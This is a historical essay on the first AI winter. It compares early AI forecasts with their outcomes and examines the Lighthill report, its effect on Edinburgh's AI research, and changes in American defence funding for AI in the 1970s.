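# The first AI winter (1974–1980) and what it teaches about AI forecasts

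## What was the first AI winter, and what had researchers predicted before it?

Artificial intelligence took its name from a summer workshop at Dartmouth College in 1956. John McCarthy, Marvin Minsky, Nathaniel Rochester and Claude Shannon wrote the proposal, which Dr. Dobb's reprints in part. They expected "a significant advance" on problems such as language and abstraction if a well-chosen group worked on them for one summer. Over the next two decades, the leading laboratories mostly wrote symbolic programs, in which the programmer supplied explicit rules and the computer searched through the steps those rules allowed. The work needed large, expensive machines that few organizations would pay for. ARPA, the US defence research agency, reportedly spent more on AI than the rest of the world combined, mostly at MIT and Stanford, according to *There Was No ‘First AI Winter’* in Communications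 of the ACM.

An AI winter is a period of reduced funding for, and interest in, AI research. Writers usually date the first one from 1974 to 1980, after the critical Lighthill report in Britain and a turn towards military projects at ARPA. Drew McDermott of Yale used the phrase in 1984 to open a conference panel, transcribed in *The Dark Ages of AI* (McDermott, Waldrop and colleagues, 1985). He was describing a crash that might come within five years, in which companies would pull out, funding would stop and researchers would hurriedly rename their projects. He said some people already called this the "AI Winter". Writers later applied the label to the 1970s, which Communications of the ACM attributes more to online summaries than to scholarly histories.

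### The predictions and their deadlines

The best-known forecasts date from 14 November 1957, when Herbert Simon addressed the banquet of the Operations Research Society of America in Pittsburgh. He had prepared the talk with Allen Newell, and they published it as *Heuristic Problem Solving* (Simon and Newell, 1958).

Conversable Economist's *1957 when machines that think learn and create arrived* (2020) quotes Simon and Newell's reasoning at length. Well-structured problems can be stated in numbers and solved by a known procedure. Most executive decisions are different because the goal is vague or no procedure exists. Simon and Newell believed they had the beginnings of a theory of how people handle such problems using heuristics, which are rules of thumb for picking out promising steps and ignoring the rest. With J. C. Shaw, they had written a program that found proofs of theorems. Other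 groups had a program that played a fair game of checkers and one that designed small electric motors. Simon admitted that successful examples were "still very few", but he made four predictions for the next ten years, which are listed first in the table below.

The later entries come from Muehlhauser (2016), who went back to the original texts for the grant-maker Open Philanthropy.

| Date | Who | Claim | Deadline | Outcome |
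|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1957 | Simon and Newell | A computer is world chess champion, unless the rules bar it | 1967 | Deep Blue beat Garry Kasparov in 1997 |
| 1957 | Simon and Newell | A computer discovers and proves an important new theorem | 1967 | Missed; true beyond argument by 2026 |
| 1957 | Simon and Newell | A computer writes music that critics accept as having considerable aesthetic value | 1967 | Hard to score: no named critics, no test |
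| 1957 | Simon and Newell | Most theories in psychology take the form of programs or of statements about them | 1967 | Missed |
| 1960 | Simon | Machines can do any work a man can do | 1980 | Missed |
| 1961 | Minsky | Machines "may surpass us in general intelligence" within "our lifetime" | Minsky died in 2016 | Not in his lifetime, though he wrote only "may" |
| 1962 | I. J. Good | Machines design better machines, and science advances explosively | 1978 | Missed |
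| 1967 | Minsky | The problem of creating AI is "substantially solved" within a generation | 1990s | Missed |
| 1970 | Good | An ultraintelligent machine exists | About 1994, give or take ten years | Missed |

Computers reached champion-level chess thirty years later than predicted. Muehlhauser quotes a history by Edward Feigenbaum and Pamela McCorduck on the young researchers' faith that whoever found the essence of great chess playing would have found the core of human intellect. That belief was further off than the date, since Deep Blue played at the champion's level but could do nothing else.

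The theorem took longer, and it is debatable whether any earlier computer proof was important enough to count, but by late 2026 the prediction had clearly come true, roughly half a century late. On 20 November Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at the AI company Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture from 1859 that bears on how the prime numbers are distributed. He found it working with Anthropic's model Claude, according to Williams (2026), in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math’s most famous problem*. The proof consists of 17 million lines in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step, and the Lean and Mathlib communities certified it a day later in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026). Alpöge guided Claude for months, whereas the 1957 talk predicted that the computer would do the discovering. The 377 results that OpenAI had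 released in October come closer to that, since most of them came from a single prompt, according to the round-up by Torres (2026), in *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean*.

I. J. Good, a British mathematician and cryptologist, kept revising his forecast. In 1959 he guessed that a "really useful artificial brain" would take twenty years, multiplied or divided by one and a half, which gives a range from about 1972 to 1989. In 1962 he named 1978 and put the cost at roughly 500 million dollars, with a factor of ten either way. By 1965 he was saying only that an ultraintelligent machine, one that far surpasses every intellectual activity of the cleverest person, would more probably than not arrive before the end of the century. In 1970 he moved the date to 1994, plus or minus ten years. He had put the event sixteen years away in 1962 and now put it twenty-four years away,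 a reasonable change for someone who was noticing slow progress. Even so, his last range ended in 2004 without such a machine.

McCarthy's predictions are harder to judge. The roboticist Hans Moravec wrote in 1988 that McCarthy, when he started AI research at Stanford in 1963, aimed to have a machine with full intelligence within ten years, which Moravec thought had been plausible at the time. But that is a secondhand account written twenty-five years later. By April 1972, McCarthy thought the job might take five years or five hundred, because some fundamental discoveries had yet to be made. He gave a reporter the same range in 1977 and added that the field needed "1.7 Einsteins and 0.3 of the Manhattan Project", with the Einsteins coming first. Such a wide range is barely a forecast, but by giving it McCarthy acknowledged that nobody knew how long the work would take.

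Much of the reason the early dates slipped so badly is the combinatorial explosion. As a problem gets larger, the number of possibilities a program must search grows until no computer can keep up. Michie (1973), in *Machines and the Theory of Intelligence*, called this the natural enemy of the AI researcher and illustrated it with a puzzle of McCarthy's. Two opposite corners are cut off a chessboard, and the task is to cover the remaining 62 squares with 31 dominoes, each lying across two neighbouring squares. A program that works by trial and error has too many arrangements to try, and a larger board makes the search hopeless. But opposite corners have the same colour, so removing them leaves unequal numbers of light and dark squares. Since every domino must cover one of each, the covering is impossible on a board of any even size. Heuristics of the 1957 kind could shorten a search, but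 getting a program to find the fact that makes the search unnecessary was still an open problem in 1973.

### Two disputed quotations

Simon wrote in 1960 that within twenty years machines would be capable of "doing any work that a man can do", which is probably the most quoted forecast in the history of the field. RealClearBooks' *Computers Don't Give a Damn* (2020) dates the sentence to 1965, which would move the deadline from 1980 to 1985, but Muehlhauser cites it from the 1960 text. Muehlhauser argues that the forecast is milder in context. Simon went on to say that people would keep their greatest comparative advantage in operating earth-moving equipment, some manual work, face-to-face services and "some kinds of nonprogrammed problem solving", so perhaps he did not have human-level AI in mind.

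This reading confuses Simon's claim about what machines could do with his claim about jobs. He began the sentence about capability with "Technologically" and the one about jobs with "Economically". The claim about jobs concerned comparative advantage, which determines who should do a job given what else each party could be doing. Suppose a machine gets through ten times as much paperwork as a clerk and moves twice as much earth as a man on a digger. It still makes sense to put the machine on the paperwork and leave the man on the digger, because he is less far behind there. People can therefore keep a comparative advantage even if machines outdo them at everything.

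Simon made a similar forecast in 1960, in a passage quoted by Communications of the ACM. He predicted that "the technical capability of substituting machines for any and all human functions in organizations" was "much less than 25 years" away. He expected machines to match the brain's problem-solving abilities within a decade, and he joked that the future workforce would have more elephant drivers and wheelbarrow pushers and fewer scientists and executives. The context moderates his economic forecast but not his technical one. However, Simon was writing about jobs, and having a different machine for every job is not quite the same as having a single machine with the breadth of a human mind.

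The other quotation is much less reliable. In November 1970 *Life* magazine ran an article by Brad Darrach about Shakey, a mobile robot at the Stanford Research Institute. Darrach quoted Minsky as predicting that "in from three to eight years" there would be a machine with the general intelligence of an average human being, able to read Shakespeare, grease a car and play office politics. A few months after that, its powers would be "incalculable". Darrach wrote that other researchers thought this a little wishful and said they would need fifteen years.

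Minsky denied having said it. The AI historians McCorduck and Daniel Crevier report that he wrote a rebuttal, and in an interview published in 1997 he called the quotation "made up". He had an obvious motive to disown it, and Muehlhauser, who collected this evidence, was still looking for a copy of the rebuttal in 2016. Darrach's article itself gives a better reason to doubt the quotation. Darrach misspelt the robot's name throughout and called Alan Turing "Ronald". He wrote that the robot could explore the moon for months without instructions from earth, but according to Crevier it could barely get down a straight corridor. Bert Raphael, who worked on the project and spent a lot of time with Darrach, said the team was changing computer systems during Darrach's visit and so never demonstrated anything for him.

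The quotation also fits poorly with what Minsky had published under his own name three years earlier, in 1967, which was "within a generation". The 1967 sentence is the better one to judge him by, even though he recalled in the 1997 interview that his view around 1970 had been the same as McCarthy's, anywhere from four to four hundred years. The earliest record Muehlhauser found of Minsky endorsing that range is from 1981, and the range is inconsistent with being "convinced" in 1967 that a generation would be enough.

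### What most computer scientists expected in 1972

Simon, Minsky and Good are famous partly because they were bold, so their forecasts are a poor guide to what the field as a whole believed. The earliest survey of expert opinion dates from 1972. Michie, who worked in the Department of Machine Intelligence at Edinburgh, published a graph of answers from a poll of 67 computer scientists in Britain and the United States, all of whom worked on machine intelligence or on something near it. One question asked how many years would pass before a computing system showed intelligence at adult human level. In Muehlhauser's tabulation:

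| Answer | Share | Latest date implied | Position in 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 years or less | 27% | 1992 | Out of time |
| 20 to 50 years | 32% | 2022 | Out of time |
| More than 50 years | 42% | none | Still standing |

(The shares add to 101 because of rounding.) Nearly three quarters of the respondents put human-level AI later than 1992, whereas Simon's deadline had been 1980. Good's 1994 and Minsky's "generation" would have placed them close to the optimistic quarter. *Forecasting and assessing the impact of artificial intelligence on society* (Firschein, Fischler and colleagues, 1973), which reprinted the poll as a table, also described machines as "still remote" from a level of intelligence comparable to human thought.

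Grace (2015), in *Michie and overoptimism*, notes that these answers look ordinary. The median was fifty years, which is longer than the median in almost every survey taken between then and 2015. When Grace wrote, almost three quarters of the predictions had not yet been shown wrong. The fifty years ended in 2022, when no machine could do the full range of an adult's intellectual work, so well over half of the respondents have now turned out too optimistic. Those who said "more than fifty years" were right to expect a long wait, but they gave no latest date, so no delay could prove them wrong.

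The poll is fairly weak evidence. AI Impacts' *Michie Survey* points out that the article gives almost no information about method, and that it is unclear whether Michie ran the poll himself. Grace counts sixty-three answers and apparently only five options, so someone whose estimate was thirty-five years may have chosen fifty. Nobody seems to have asked how confident the respondents were. They had also watched fifteen years of slow progress since the Pittsburgh talk, so their caution in 1972 does not show that Simon was unusually optimistic in 1957, and there is no earlier survey that could settle the question.

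The same poll included a question on the risk of an eventual "takeover" of human affairs by intelligent machines. About half of respondents called the risk negligible, most of the others called it substantial, and a few chose "overwhelming". In June of that year, Michie, McCarthy and eight other men met at Villa Serbelloni on Lake Como to discuss such dangers, and they put off any action until machines were more capable. Powell (2023), in *The ‘artificial intelligentsia’ and its discontents*, examined the meeting's archives and thinks their plea that it was "too early" was disingenuous, in part because they feared for their funding. If she is right, what researchers said that year about distant dates was not always a disinterested estimate. It is impossible to tell whether any of this affected the poll.

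Michie did not claim much for the figures. He wrote that there was no objective basis for predicting the rate of progress and that one could only record samples of opinion.

### The doubters, and whether one could have known

The philosopher Hubert Dreyfus wrote the most substantial critique of the period, a 1965 report for the RAND Corporation called "Alchemy and Artificial Intelligence". He argued that people see at once which features of a situation matter and tolerate ambiguity easily, and that programs that work through explicit rules had no equivalent abilities. Few people in the field replied, and some of those who did misstated his case. Muehlhauser expected little from a scholar of Heidegger, but after reading the report he thought Dreyfus had been largely correct about the AI of the 1960s, and for roughly the right reasons.

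Dreyfus was careless about scope, though. He often wrote that something was impossible for a "digital computer" when his argument applied only to computers programmed in the symbolic style. Readers who took him literally would have drawn a conclusion that later machines refuted. His remark that no chess program could play "even amateur chess" was true when he made it, as RealClearBooks notes, but it was no guide to what chess programs could do by 1997, when Deep Blue beat world champion Garry Kasparov.

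Shannon is in some ways the more impressive case because he was an insider who had founded information theory and was one of the four men who signed the Dartmouth proposal. At a panel discussion in 1961, he accepted that a computer can imitate any process that someone can describe exactly, but observed that nobody could describe the brain exactly. Pattern recognition, judgement and insight were proving hard. He suggested that they might need a different type of computer, in which many components share the work at once and none has a simple function that one can name. That is a fair description of a modern neural network, although today's networks run on digital chips rather than the new kind of machine he had in mind.

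In 1963 Shannon added that first-rate machine translation would require some primitive grasp of meaning, which might take a long time. A decade later Michie called translation "the graveyard of many well-financed projects" and gave the same reason. Shannon also expected few spectacular results from brain-like networks for a decade or two, and he thought machines that outsmart people were "a long way in the future". His timing was better than anyone else's in the table above. He was less accurate about heuristic programming, where he hoped for remarkable advances in the next ten or twenty years.

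Some of the sceptics' arguments were weak. In 1961 the librarian Mortimer Taube argued that Gödel's incompleteness theorem, a result about the limits of formal systems in mathematics, ruled out machine intelligence. He did not explain why the theorem wouldn't also apply to human brains.

Muehlhauser asked himself whether a careful reader at the time could have told which predictions to trust. He thinks that if he had read for fewer than fifteen hours and talked mostly with optimists such as Simon and Minsky, he might well have shared their optimism. With more than forty hours of reading, he would probably have reached a view close to Shannon's. He grants that he is guessing with hindsight, and that long-range forecasting had a prestige in the 1960s that it lost because of later research on expert judgement.

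There is some evidence that does not depend on hindsight. John Pierce, a research director at Bell Labs, spoke at the 1961 panel and told the audience that he was no expert on computers. McCarthy told him that his picture of the field was "almost completely false". Minsky said that the IBM 704, a machine of the 1950s, might conceivably be as intelligent as a man in fairly broad areas if only it had more memory, though he doubted it. Pierce answered that these were nice bets, and asked how long he would have to wait. He had no theory of intelligence to set against theirs. He had noticed that they offered no date and no way of losing. Specialist knowledge could do the same work on a narrower front: Chess Programming Wiki's *Herbert Simon* preserves the recollection of someone who had seen articles on the program behind the chess prediction and laughed, knowing too much about chess to believe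 it. (It is a late recollection, and puts the talk in 1956.)

A reader at the time could have learned that the confident forecasts rested on a handful of programs, because Simon said so in the talk itself. They could also have learned that serious people in the field did not share those forecasts. After 1967, they could have compared the four predictions in the Pittsburgh talk with what had happened. But they could not have found a well-founded date to replace the bad ones.

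Missed deadlines did not stop AI researchers from making optimistic predictions. Around 1974, Eugene Charniak told his fellow researcher Roger Schank that Schank was promising too much. Schank replied that he thought he could do it all in ten years. According to the transcript by McDermott and colleagues, Schank recounted this exchange on the 1984 panel and admitted that the ten years were up, he had not done it, and he was no longer sure that fifty would be enough.

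## What did the Lighthill report say, and what did it do to British research?

Brian Flowers, the head of the Science Research Council (SRC), requested the Lighthill report, though people often say that Parliament commissioned it. The SRC was the main source of money for scientific research in British universities. It was getting more and more applications for AI grants from several disciplines and wanted an outsider's general view of the field. Flowers chose James Lighthill, the Lucasian Professor of Applied Mathematics at Cambridge, who had made his name in fluid dynamics and said he had no previous acquaintance with AI.

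Lighthill finished the report in July 1972 and called it a highly personal view, formed in two months of reading and talking to researchers. Agar's *What is science for?* (2020) reports an estimate, found in Lighthill's papers, of thirty-nine days' work at £12.60 a day, or £491.40 in all. The SRC published the report early in 1973 with four replies, and Chilton Computing's *Lighthill Report* reprints the whole collection. The published version omits everything Lighthill wrote about particular British projects. It contains no costed recommendations and no instruction to close a laboratory.

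### Categories A, B and C

Lighthill sorted AI research by its long-term purpose. Category A, advanced automation, aimed to replace people with machines at particular jobs, such as reading print, translating, proving theorems or working out chemical structures. Category C used computers to build and test theories of the central nervous system, so it belonged with psychology and neurobiology. Category B lay between them, and its letter stood for both "bridge" and "building robots". Lighthill used "robot" to mean any device or program that imitates some human abilities without doing a useful job, so chess programs counted as well as machines with cameras and arms.

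He thought all three had fallen short of their promises. He compared category A unfavorably with what ordinary engineers had achieved in the same years. A British firm had used classical control technology to build an automatic landing system for large aircraft that outperformed human pilots. Meanwhile, AI researchers had spent heavily on machine recognition of ordinary speech, and Lighthill thought all of that money was wasted. Their best success was Dendral, a program that inferred the structure of molecules from mass-spectrometer readings. It worked because its makers had put a great deal of detailed chemistry into it. Lighthill concluded that programs did well when they contained a lot of knowledge about one subject, and badly when their designers aimed for generality.

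Category C had a similar record. Its models had helped psychologists discard theories that could not work, but they had produced no sudden breakthrough. Lighthill considered this mixture of disappointment and solid achievement typical of science.

He was much harder on category B because he thought it was justified only by what it could contribute to A and C. He granted that it had produced some useful programming languages. But robots needed a lot of computer time just to tell everyday objects apart against a plain background, and general problem-solving programs had always disappointed on actual problems. He admired a program by Terry Winograd of MIT that could hold a typed conversation about coloured blocks on an imaginary table. But it took a large computer and very sophisticated programming to produce even a slow conversation about a tiny world, and he doubted that the method would extend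 to a bigger one.

Stuart Sutherland, an experimental psychologist at Sussex, replied that B should stand for "basic" research. Its aim, he argued, was to find out what mechanisms can produce intelligent behaviour, regardless of whether brains use them or whether they are the cheapest way to do a job. Robots were useful because they stopped researchers from tidying up the input. Nobody had realized how messy most visual scenes are until someone connected a camera to a computer. Donald Michie, who had founded AI research at Edinburgh, compared robots to wind tunnels. He argued that the bridge between aircraft design and the study of birds is aerodynamics, not "building wind tunnels". AI had no equivalent theory yet, and robots were meant to help develop one.

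John McCarthy made the same objection in his 1974 *Review of "Artificial Intelligence"*. He wrote that the three categories had no place for studying problem-solving independently of both applications and brains, which he said was, or should be, the field's main scientific activity. The weakest point in Lighthill's case is his assumption that category B had no aims of its own, which allowed him to count any result that did not help A or C as a failure.

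The boundaries were also hard to apply. Lighthill considered factory assembly one of the most promising parts of category A. By 1973, Michie's department had a robot, Freddy II, that could assemble objects from a heap of parts (Howe, *Artificial Intelligence at Edinburgh University*, 2007). Freddy II was both a robot-building project and research on automatic assembly. The scheme may have come from Michie. In a mid-1960s survey of British computing for the SRC, he had drawn automation and brain research as the two ends of a dumbbell, joined by a bridge with a question mark on it. Agar thinks Lighthill must have borrowed the picture, directly or indirectly.

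### The combinatorial explosion

Lighthill singled out one general cause of the disappointments, researchers' failure to recognize the implications of the combinatorial explosion. Suppose a program has to choose among 30 options at each step, roughly as many as a chess player faces. Five steps allow 30 × 30 × 30 × 30 × 30 sequences, or 24.3 million. A computer that checks a million a second gets through them in 24 seconds. Ten steps allow about 590 trillion sequences, and the same computer needs nearly 19 years.

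In general, *n* options at each of *r* steps give *n*^*r* sequences. Faster hardware makes little difference. A computer a thousand times as fast could search seven steps in about 22 seconds, a gain of only two steps.

Heuristics help much more. If a rule of thumb keeps only the three most promising options at each step, ten steps leave 59,049 sequences, which the original computer checks in a fraction of a second. But the explosion still happens with longer sequences. Twenty steps take almost an hour, and thirty take more than six years. The rule may also discard the right answer.

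Lighthill accepted that heuristics worked but objected that people had to supply them. A chess program chose its moves with a formula for judging positions, which human players had built from their own experience. In his view, the computer contributed speed and reliability while the humans supplied the intelligence. A program covering a wide range of subjects would need far more of this knowledge, and he expected the combinatorial explosion to defeat any attempt to have the machine organize it.

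Sutherland and McCarthy protested that AI researchers had known about the combinatorial explosion for years. McCarthy pointed out that "heuristic" usually meant a device for reducing it. He also corrected Lighthill on chess, where experiments had shown that choosing which lines of play to examine mattered even more than judging the final position. These corrections are fair, but they do not solve the problem. Sutherland admitted that there was no solution in sight for getting a program to create its own heuristics. McCarthy wrote that most researchers wanted better ways to represent knowledge before they tackled acquiring it automatically. The two sides largely agreed about what programs could not do in 1972, but disagreed about whether research into overcoming those limits was worth funding.

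### Failed predictions as evidence

Lighthill also used the field's forecasts against it. Researchers had started out around 1950 or 1960 with high hopes that, by 1972, were "very far from having been realised". He conceded that it might be fairer to judge robotics by its achievements than by past expectations, but he thought the comparison with expectations was justified because some people were still making wild predictions. In letters to him that year, "able and respected scientists", whom he did not name, had suggested that an all-purpose intelligence with human-scale knowledge was possible in the 1980s, and that machine intelligence might exceed human intelligence by 2000. It was too early to call these predictions wrong, but he thought it wise to compare earlier predictions with the results before believing the new ones.

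Sutherland called the wilder forecasts irrelevant to the merit of the work. It would have been remarkable, he argued, if a handful of scientists had matched a million years of human evolution in twenty-five years. He was right that a useful result is no less useful because somebody promised a bigger one. But a missed forecast can still be evidence about a method, and McCarthy explained how, although he thought Lighthill had "missed". Researchers occasionally invented general schemes that were supposed to handle any problem once given the relevant knowledge. Two of these schemes led to published predictions of what computers would do by certain dates. McCarthy wrote that if the inventors had been right about their schemes, the computers might have met those dates. The missed dates were therefore evidence against those schemes, but not against every other way of building an intelligent machine.

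Lighthill argued his case on television in 1973, in the BBC series *Controversy*. Rupert Cole (2017) writes that each speaker in the series defended a contentious thesis in front of a panel of opponents and an audience at the Royal Institution in London. Lighthill's thesis was that the general-purpose robot is a mirage. AIAI's *BBC TV* (2017) dates the debate to June and lists Michie, McCarthy and the psychologist Richard Gregory as the other speakers. The programme's listing, *Professor Sir James Lighthill argues that The General-Purpose Robot is a Mirage*, reminded viewers of predictions that robots would compete with human beings over a wide range of activities by 2000, and asked whether these dreams were fading.

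In his notes for the debate, *Outline of Debate Presentation*, McCarthy (1973) complained that Lighthill had not even recognized the study of intellectual mechanisms as a proposition to refute. McCarthy (1974) wrote in a letter that the broadcast was edited fairly and that the tape was representative of what the speakers had said.

### Lighthill's own forecasts

Lighthill ended with a forecast for the next twenty-five years, to 1997, and refused to speculate beyond the end of the century. Some of the statements below describe the state of the art in 1972, but he used them to argue about what was feasible, so checking them too is reasonable.

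| Subject | Lighthill in 1972 | Position in 1997 |
|---|---|---|
| General systems that learn and handle a large body of knowledge | Unrealistic to expect in the twentieth century | Right |
| Handwriting | Recognition "appears completely out of reach" | Wrong: banks had machines that read handwritten cheques |
| Speech | Learning seems feasible only for tiny vocabularies, such as the ten digits | Wrong: shops sold dictation software that knew tens of thousands of words |
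| Chess | Masters easily beat the best programs | Deep Blue beat the world champion in May |
| AI as a field | It splits up, as A and C join their neighbouring disciplines and B loses prestige and money | Partly right |

Lighthill's first forecast was his best. He presented it as the general conclusion of people who had studied the work, and most respondents to the 1972 poll were cautious too. It was correct, while the predictions in the letters about the 1980s were wrong. He was also wise to attach a date. If he had claimed that such systems were impossible, today's large language models, which learn from enormous bodies of text and can discuss almost any subject, would have proved him wrong.

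He did worst on handwriting and speech, partly because he put too much weight on the combinatorial explosion. The number of possible sequences is an obstacle only if a program has to check them one at a time. Suppose again that there are ten stages with 30 options each, and the score for each option depends only on the option just before it. A program can then keep the best route to each of the 30 options at every stage and discard the rest. It finds the best of the 590 trillion sequences with about 8,100 comparisons. Speech recognizers used this method, with scores learned from recordings. It doesn't work for problems such as chess, which can't be divided into stages this way.

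On chess, Lighthill and McCarthy were each half right. McCarthy bet £250 that programs would improve on amateur play by 1978, and he lost. He also thought master-level play would probably require programs that could recognize patterns corresponding to "chess ideas". Deep Blue won mainly by searching very fast, using a formula for judging positions that its makers had tuned with grandmasters' help. That is close to Lighthill's description of how chess programs worked, although he had found their results discouraging.

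In a 1986 interview that Agar cites, Lighthill said that AI had developed "very much as I forecast". That was a reasonable claim at the time, because the commercial successes of the early 1980s were expert systems, programs that held detailed knowledge of one narrow subject. Research on vision, speech and robotics had also become more specialized. But the field did not split up into its applications. Edinburgh had a Department of Artificial Intelligence until 1998, when, as Howe recounts, the university merged it with cognitive science and computer science, the opposite of the split Lighthill had expected. Since then, neural networks have brought language, vision and robotics closer together again.

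### What happened at Edinburgh

Edinburgh, the largest British centre for AI, was already divided before Lighthill's review. Michie wanted to find design principles for intelligent robots. Gregory and Christopher Longuet-Higgins, a theoretical chemist who had turned to the study of the mind, had joined him from Cambridge to use computers to understand people. Jon Bushell, an archivist at the Royal Society, describes quarrels over administrative work and access to computers. Gregory left in 1970. Howe, who took over Gregory's group and later led the department, writes that the SRC invited Lighthill to review the field because it had learned of the discord.

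After the report appeared, the University of Edinburgh held its own review, which recommended in 1974 that AI research continue under a different structure. The university created a single Department of Artificial Intelligence and put Michie in a separate research unit. Longuet-Higgins left for Sussex. Bushell writes that British funding for basic AI research dried up quickly, and Howe describes a massive loss of confidence among British academics that lasted a decade. Histories differ on whether two or three universities kept substantial AI groups. Those that count three usually list Edinburgh, Sussex and Essex.

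It is hard to establish how much money the SRC withdrew, because the histories of Edinburgh give staff numbers rather than grants. *A Short History of the Early Years of Artificial Intelligence at Edinburgh* (Williams, Galanos and Yang, 2024) reports that the new department had only four academic staff by 1979. That number somewhat exaggerates the damage, because some researchers who had left the department were still working in Britain. Michie was in his own unit, Longuet-Higgins was at Sussex, and two leading theorists, Rod Burstall and Gordon Plotkin, moved to Edinburgh's computer science department that year.

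The researchers who stayed did important work with little money. Geoffrey Hinton, later famous for his work on neural networks, finished his doctorate on computer vision in 1977 under Longuet-Higgins. David Warren and his colleagues wrote a compiler for Prolog, a programming language based on logic, which made the language practical for many more users. Prolog then influenced Japan's Fifth Generation project, a government programme to build a new type of computer. The British government responded in 1983 with the Alvey Programme, which paid companies and universities to work together on information technology. The Edinburgh department grew from four academic staff to fifteen with Alvey money and related funds, which its research in the lean years had indirectly helped to bring in.

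Official opinion of AI had already begun to improve. Roger Needham, a Cambridge computer scientist, had basically agreed with Lighthill in one of the 1973 replies and called "artificial intelligence" a rather pernicious label. In October 1982 he and Peter Swinnerton-Dyer wrote a new review of British AI, and Agar notes that they recommended significantly upgrading Edinburgh's staff and facilities.

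### Was the verdict decided in advance?

Lighthill presented his report as independent, but Agar found that the SRC gave him "a preliminary steer" on its direction. The historian Thomas Haigh goes further, writing in Communications of the ACM that the SRC commissioned the report specifically to justify withdrawing funds from Michie's laboratory. Haigh draws on Agar's study, but Agar's stated finding is weaker, because a funder can steer a report without having decided what it should conclude.

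Haigh's version also doesn't fully fit what the SRC did. The SRC printed Michie's reply alongside the report, and in 1972 a panel of its own Computing Science Committee recommended special encouragement for machine intelligence. The SRC seems to have been divided. Flowers may still have wanted an outsider's opinion to weigh against the committee's, in which case the two versions would differ less.

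Lighthill's defence of his report gives Haigh's argument a little support. In a letter of November 1982, which Agar quotes, he claimed that the report had "greatly helped AI work at Edinburgh to flourish" because it let the university reorganize "while Michie moved to the sidelines". He clearly regarded Michie's removal as a benefit, but he was writing ten years later, in response to a new review that called for more money, and removing Michie may not have been his original purpose.

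Money was another motive. Edinburgh wanted a PDP-10, the American computer most US researchers used, and Bushell thinks the SRC was worried about the cost. Even Sutherland's defence of basic AI was awkward for the British laboratories. He wanted the SRC to buy such a machine and support good researchers for five to seven years, but he also wrote that Britain had little first-class basic work and that much of it was about seven years behind the Americans. He advised against spending a large sum, such as £1 million, straight away.

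Bushell lists undelivered results among the SRC's concerns, and failed forecasts gave Lighthill an easy way to make the field look unreliable. But the forecasts do not explain why he singled out category B for criticism. Machine translation and speech recognition were among the most expensive disappointments he described, yet both belonged to category A, which he thought worth supporting. He also supported category C, whose researchers had admitted to naive optimism too. Agar traces his different treatment of category B to a principle he held throughout his career, that the best research stays close to practical problems. Lighthill had once delayed a major paper on aircraft noise for sixteen months to rewrite it for engine designers. That principle, a quarrelling department and a request for an expensive American computer would have made a strong case against Michie's laboratory even without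 the failed forecasts.

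## Why did American funding tighten, and was there a general collapse?

In the 1960s American AI depended largely on one small office, the Information Processing Techniques Office, which ARPA set up in 1962 under J. C. R. Licklider, a psychologist who wanted people and computers to solve problems together. *Strategic Computing* (Roland, 2002) describes a director, a few programme managers and a handful of support staff, who often processed a proposal in weeks or even days. The managers mostly came from the laboratories they funded and returned to them afterwards. Licklider helped a former MIT colleague develop the proposal for Project MAC, a large computing project at the university. He apparently reviewed the proposal by himself, and later returned to MIT to run the project.

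Besides MIT and Stanford, the main recipients were Carnegie Tech (now Carnegie Mellon) and, from 1966, the Stanford Research Institute (SRI). According to the National Research Council's *Funding a Revolution* (1999), Project MAC spent about a third of its $2.3 million a year on AI, with few specific objectives. Allen Newell recalled that his group at Carnegie told ARPA only in general terms what it planned to do, and that once the grant arrived, "that was our money now to go do what we wanted with". Licklider justified AI as a key to military command and control, but he interpreted that purpose so broadly that researchers could ignore applications for ten years or more.

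The same loose methods produced time-sharing, computer graphics and the ARPANET, the forerunner of the internet, so they were hardly a failure. But AI researchers had almost nothing to sell and few other sponsors, so a change of policy at one office in Washington would affect all the leading laboratories at once.

### Broken promises

The best-known explanation comes from Hans Moravec, a graduate student at Stanford in the 1970s. He told the historian Daniel Crevier that many researchers had fallen into "a web of increasing exaggeration". Their first promises to DARPA were much too optimistic, and their results fell well short. They felt they could not promise less in the next proposal, so they promised more. He said some of the agency's staff eventually lost patience and talked of teaching certain people a lesson by having their two-million-dollar-a-year contracts "cut to almost nothing".

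Moravec's mechanism is plausible, and it would explain why disappointing results did not make researchers more modest. Evidence of the punishment is harder to find. The National Research Council concluded that DARPA's AI funding for Carnegie, MIT and Stanford did not stop "or even diminish much", although the agency demanded more interim reports and more tangible results. That conclusion rests mainly on published accounts and interviews, with little use of agency records, but it would have been hard to miss if one of the three had lost nearly all of a contract that size. Moravec may well have accurately reported what was said at DARPA, but his story does not show that the cuts were made.

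Exaggeration alone also can't explain why the funders became stricter when they did. Researchers were already making extravagant predictions in the late 1950s, and ARPA funded AI generously throughout the 1960s. According to an essay in Technology's Stories, AI's promises in its first two booms were rarely kept but were essential to its funding.

### The Mansfield Amendment

The Vietnam War had turned many Americans against the military's influence on universities, and Senator Mike Mansfield wanted civilian agencies to pay for basic science instead. The Mansfield Amendment, section 203 of *Public Law 91-121* (1969), barred the Defense Department from spending that year's money on any research project without "a direct and apparent relationship to a specific military function or operation".

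Sources disagree about the date of the decisive law. Communications of the ACM puts it in 1973, but the restriction it describes matches the one Congress passed on 19 November 1969. Congress relaxed that restriction within a year. Section 204 of *Public Law 91-441* (1970) required only that a project have, in the opinion of the Secretary of Defense, a "potential relationship" to a military function. The 1973 date may have arisen because ARPA changed its name to DARPA at about that time (in 1972, according to Roland).

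The American Institute of Physics reported at the time that Mansfield had complained about the department spending $400 million a year on research unconnected with its mission. The actual cuts were much smaller. At Mansfield's request, Congress's auditors at the General Accounting Office (GAO) examined how the department had applied the law. GAO's *Implementation of 1970 Defense Procurement Authorization Act* records that the Army, Navy and Air Force reviewed about 6,600 projects and disqualified 434. Only 220 of these involved money from the 1970 budget, $8.8 million in all, or about 2% of that year's research funds.

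Other sciences suffered more directly than AI. The Air Force gave up 26 of its 27 nuclear physics projects. The Army dropped a project in mathematical theory that it had supported for fifteen years. The Navy dropped one on preventing tooth decay, reasoning that most sailors did not serve long enough to benefit. ARPA disqualified no projects. GAO thought ARPA had been lenient, and questioned a $9.6 million project to build computer tools for behavioural scientists.

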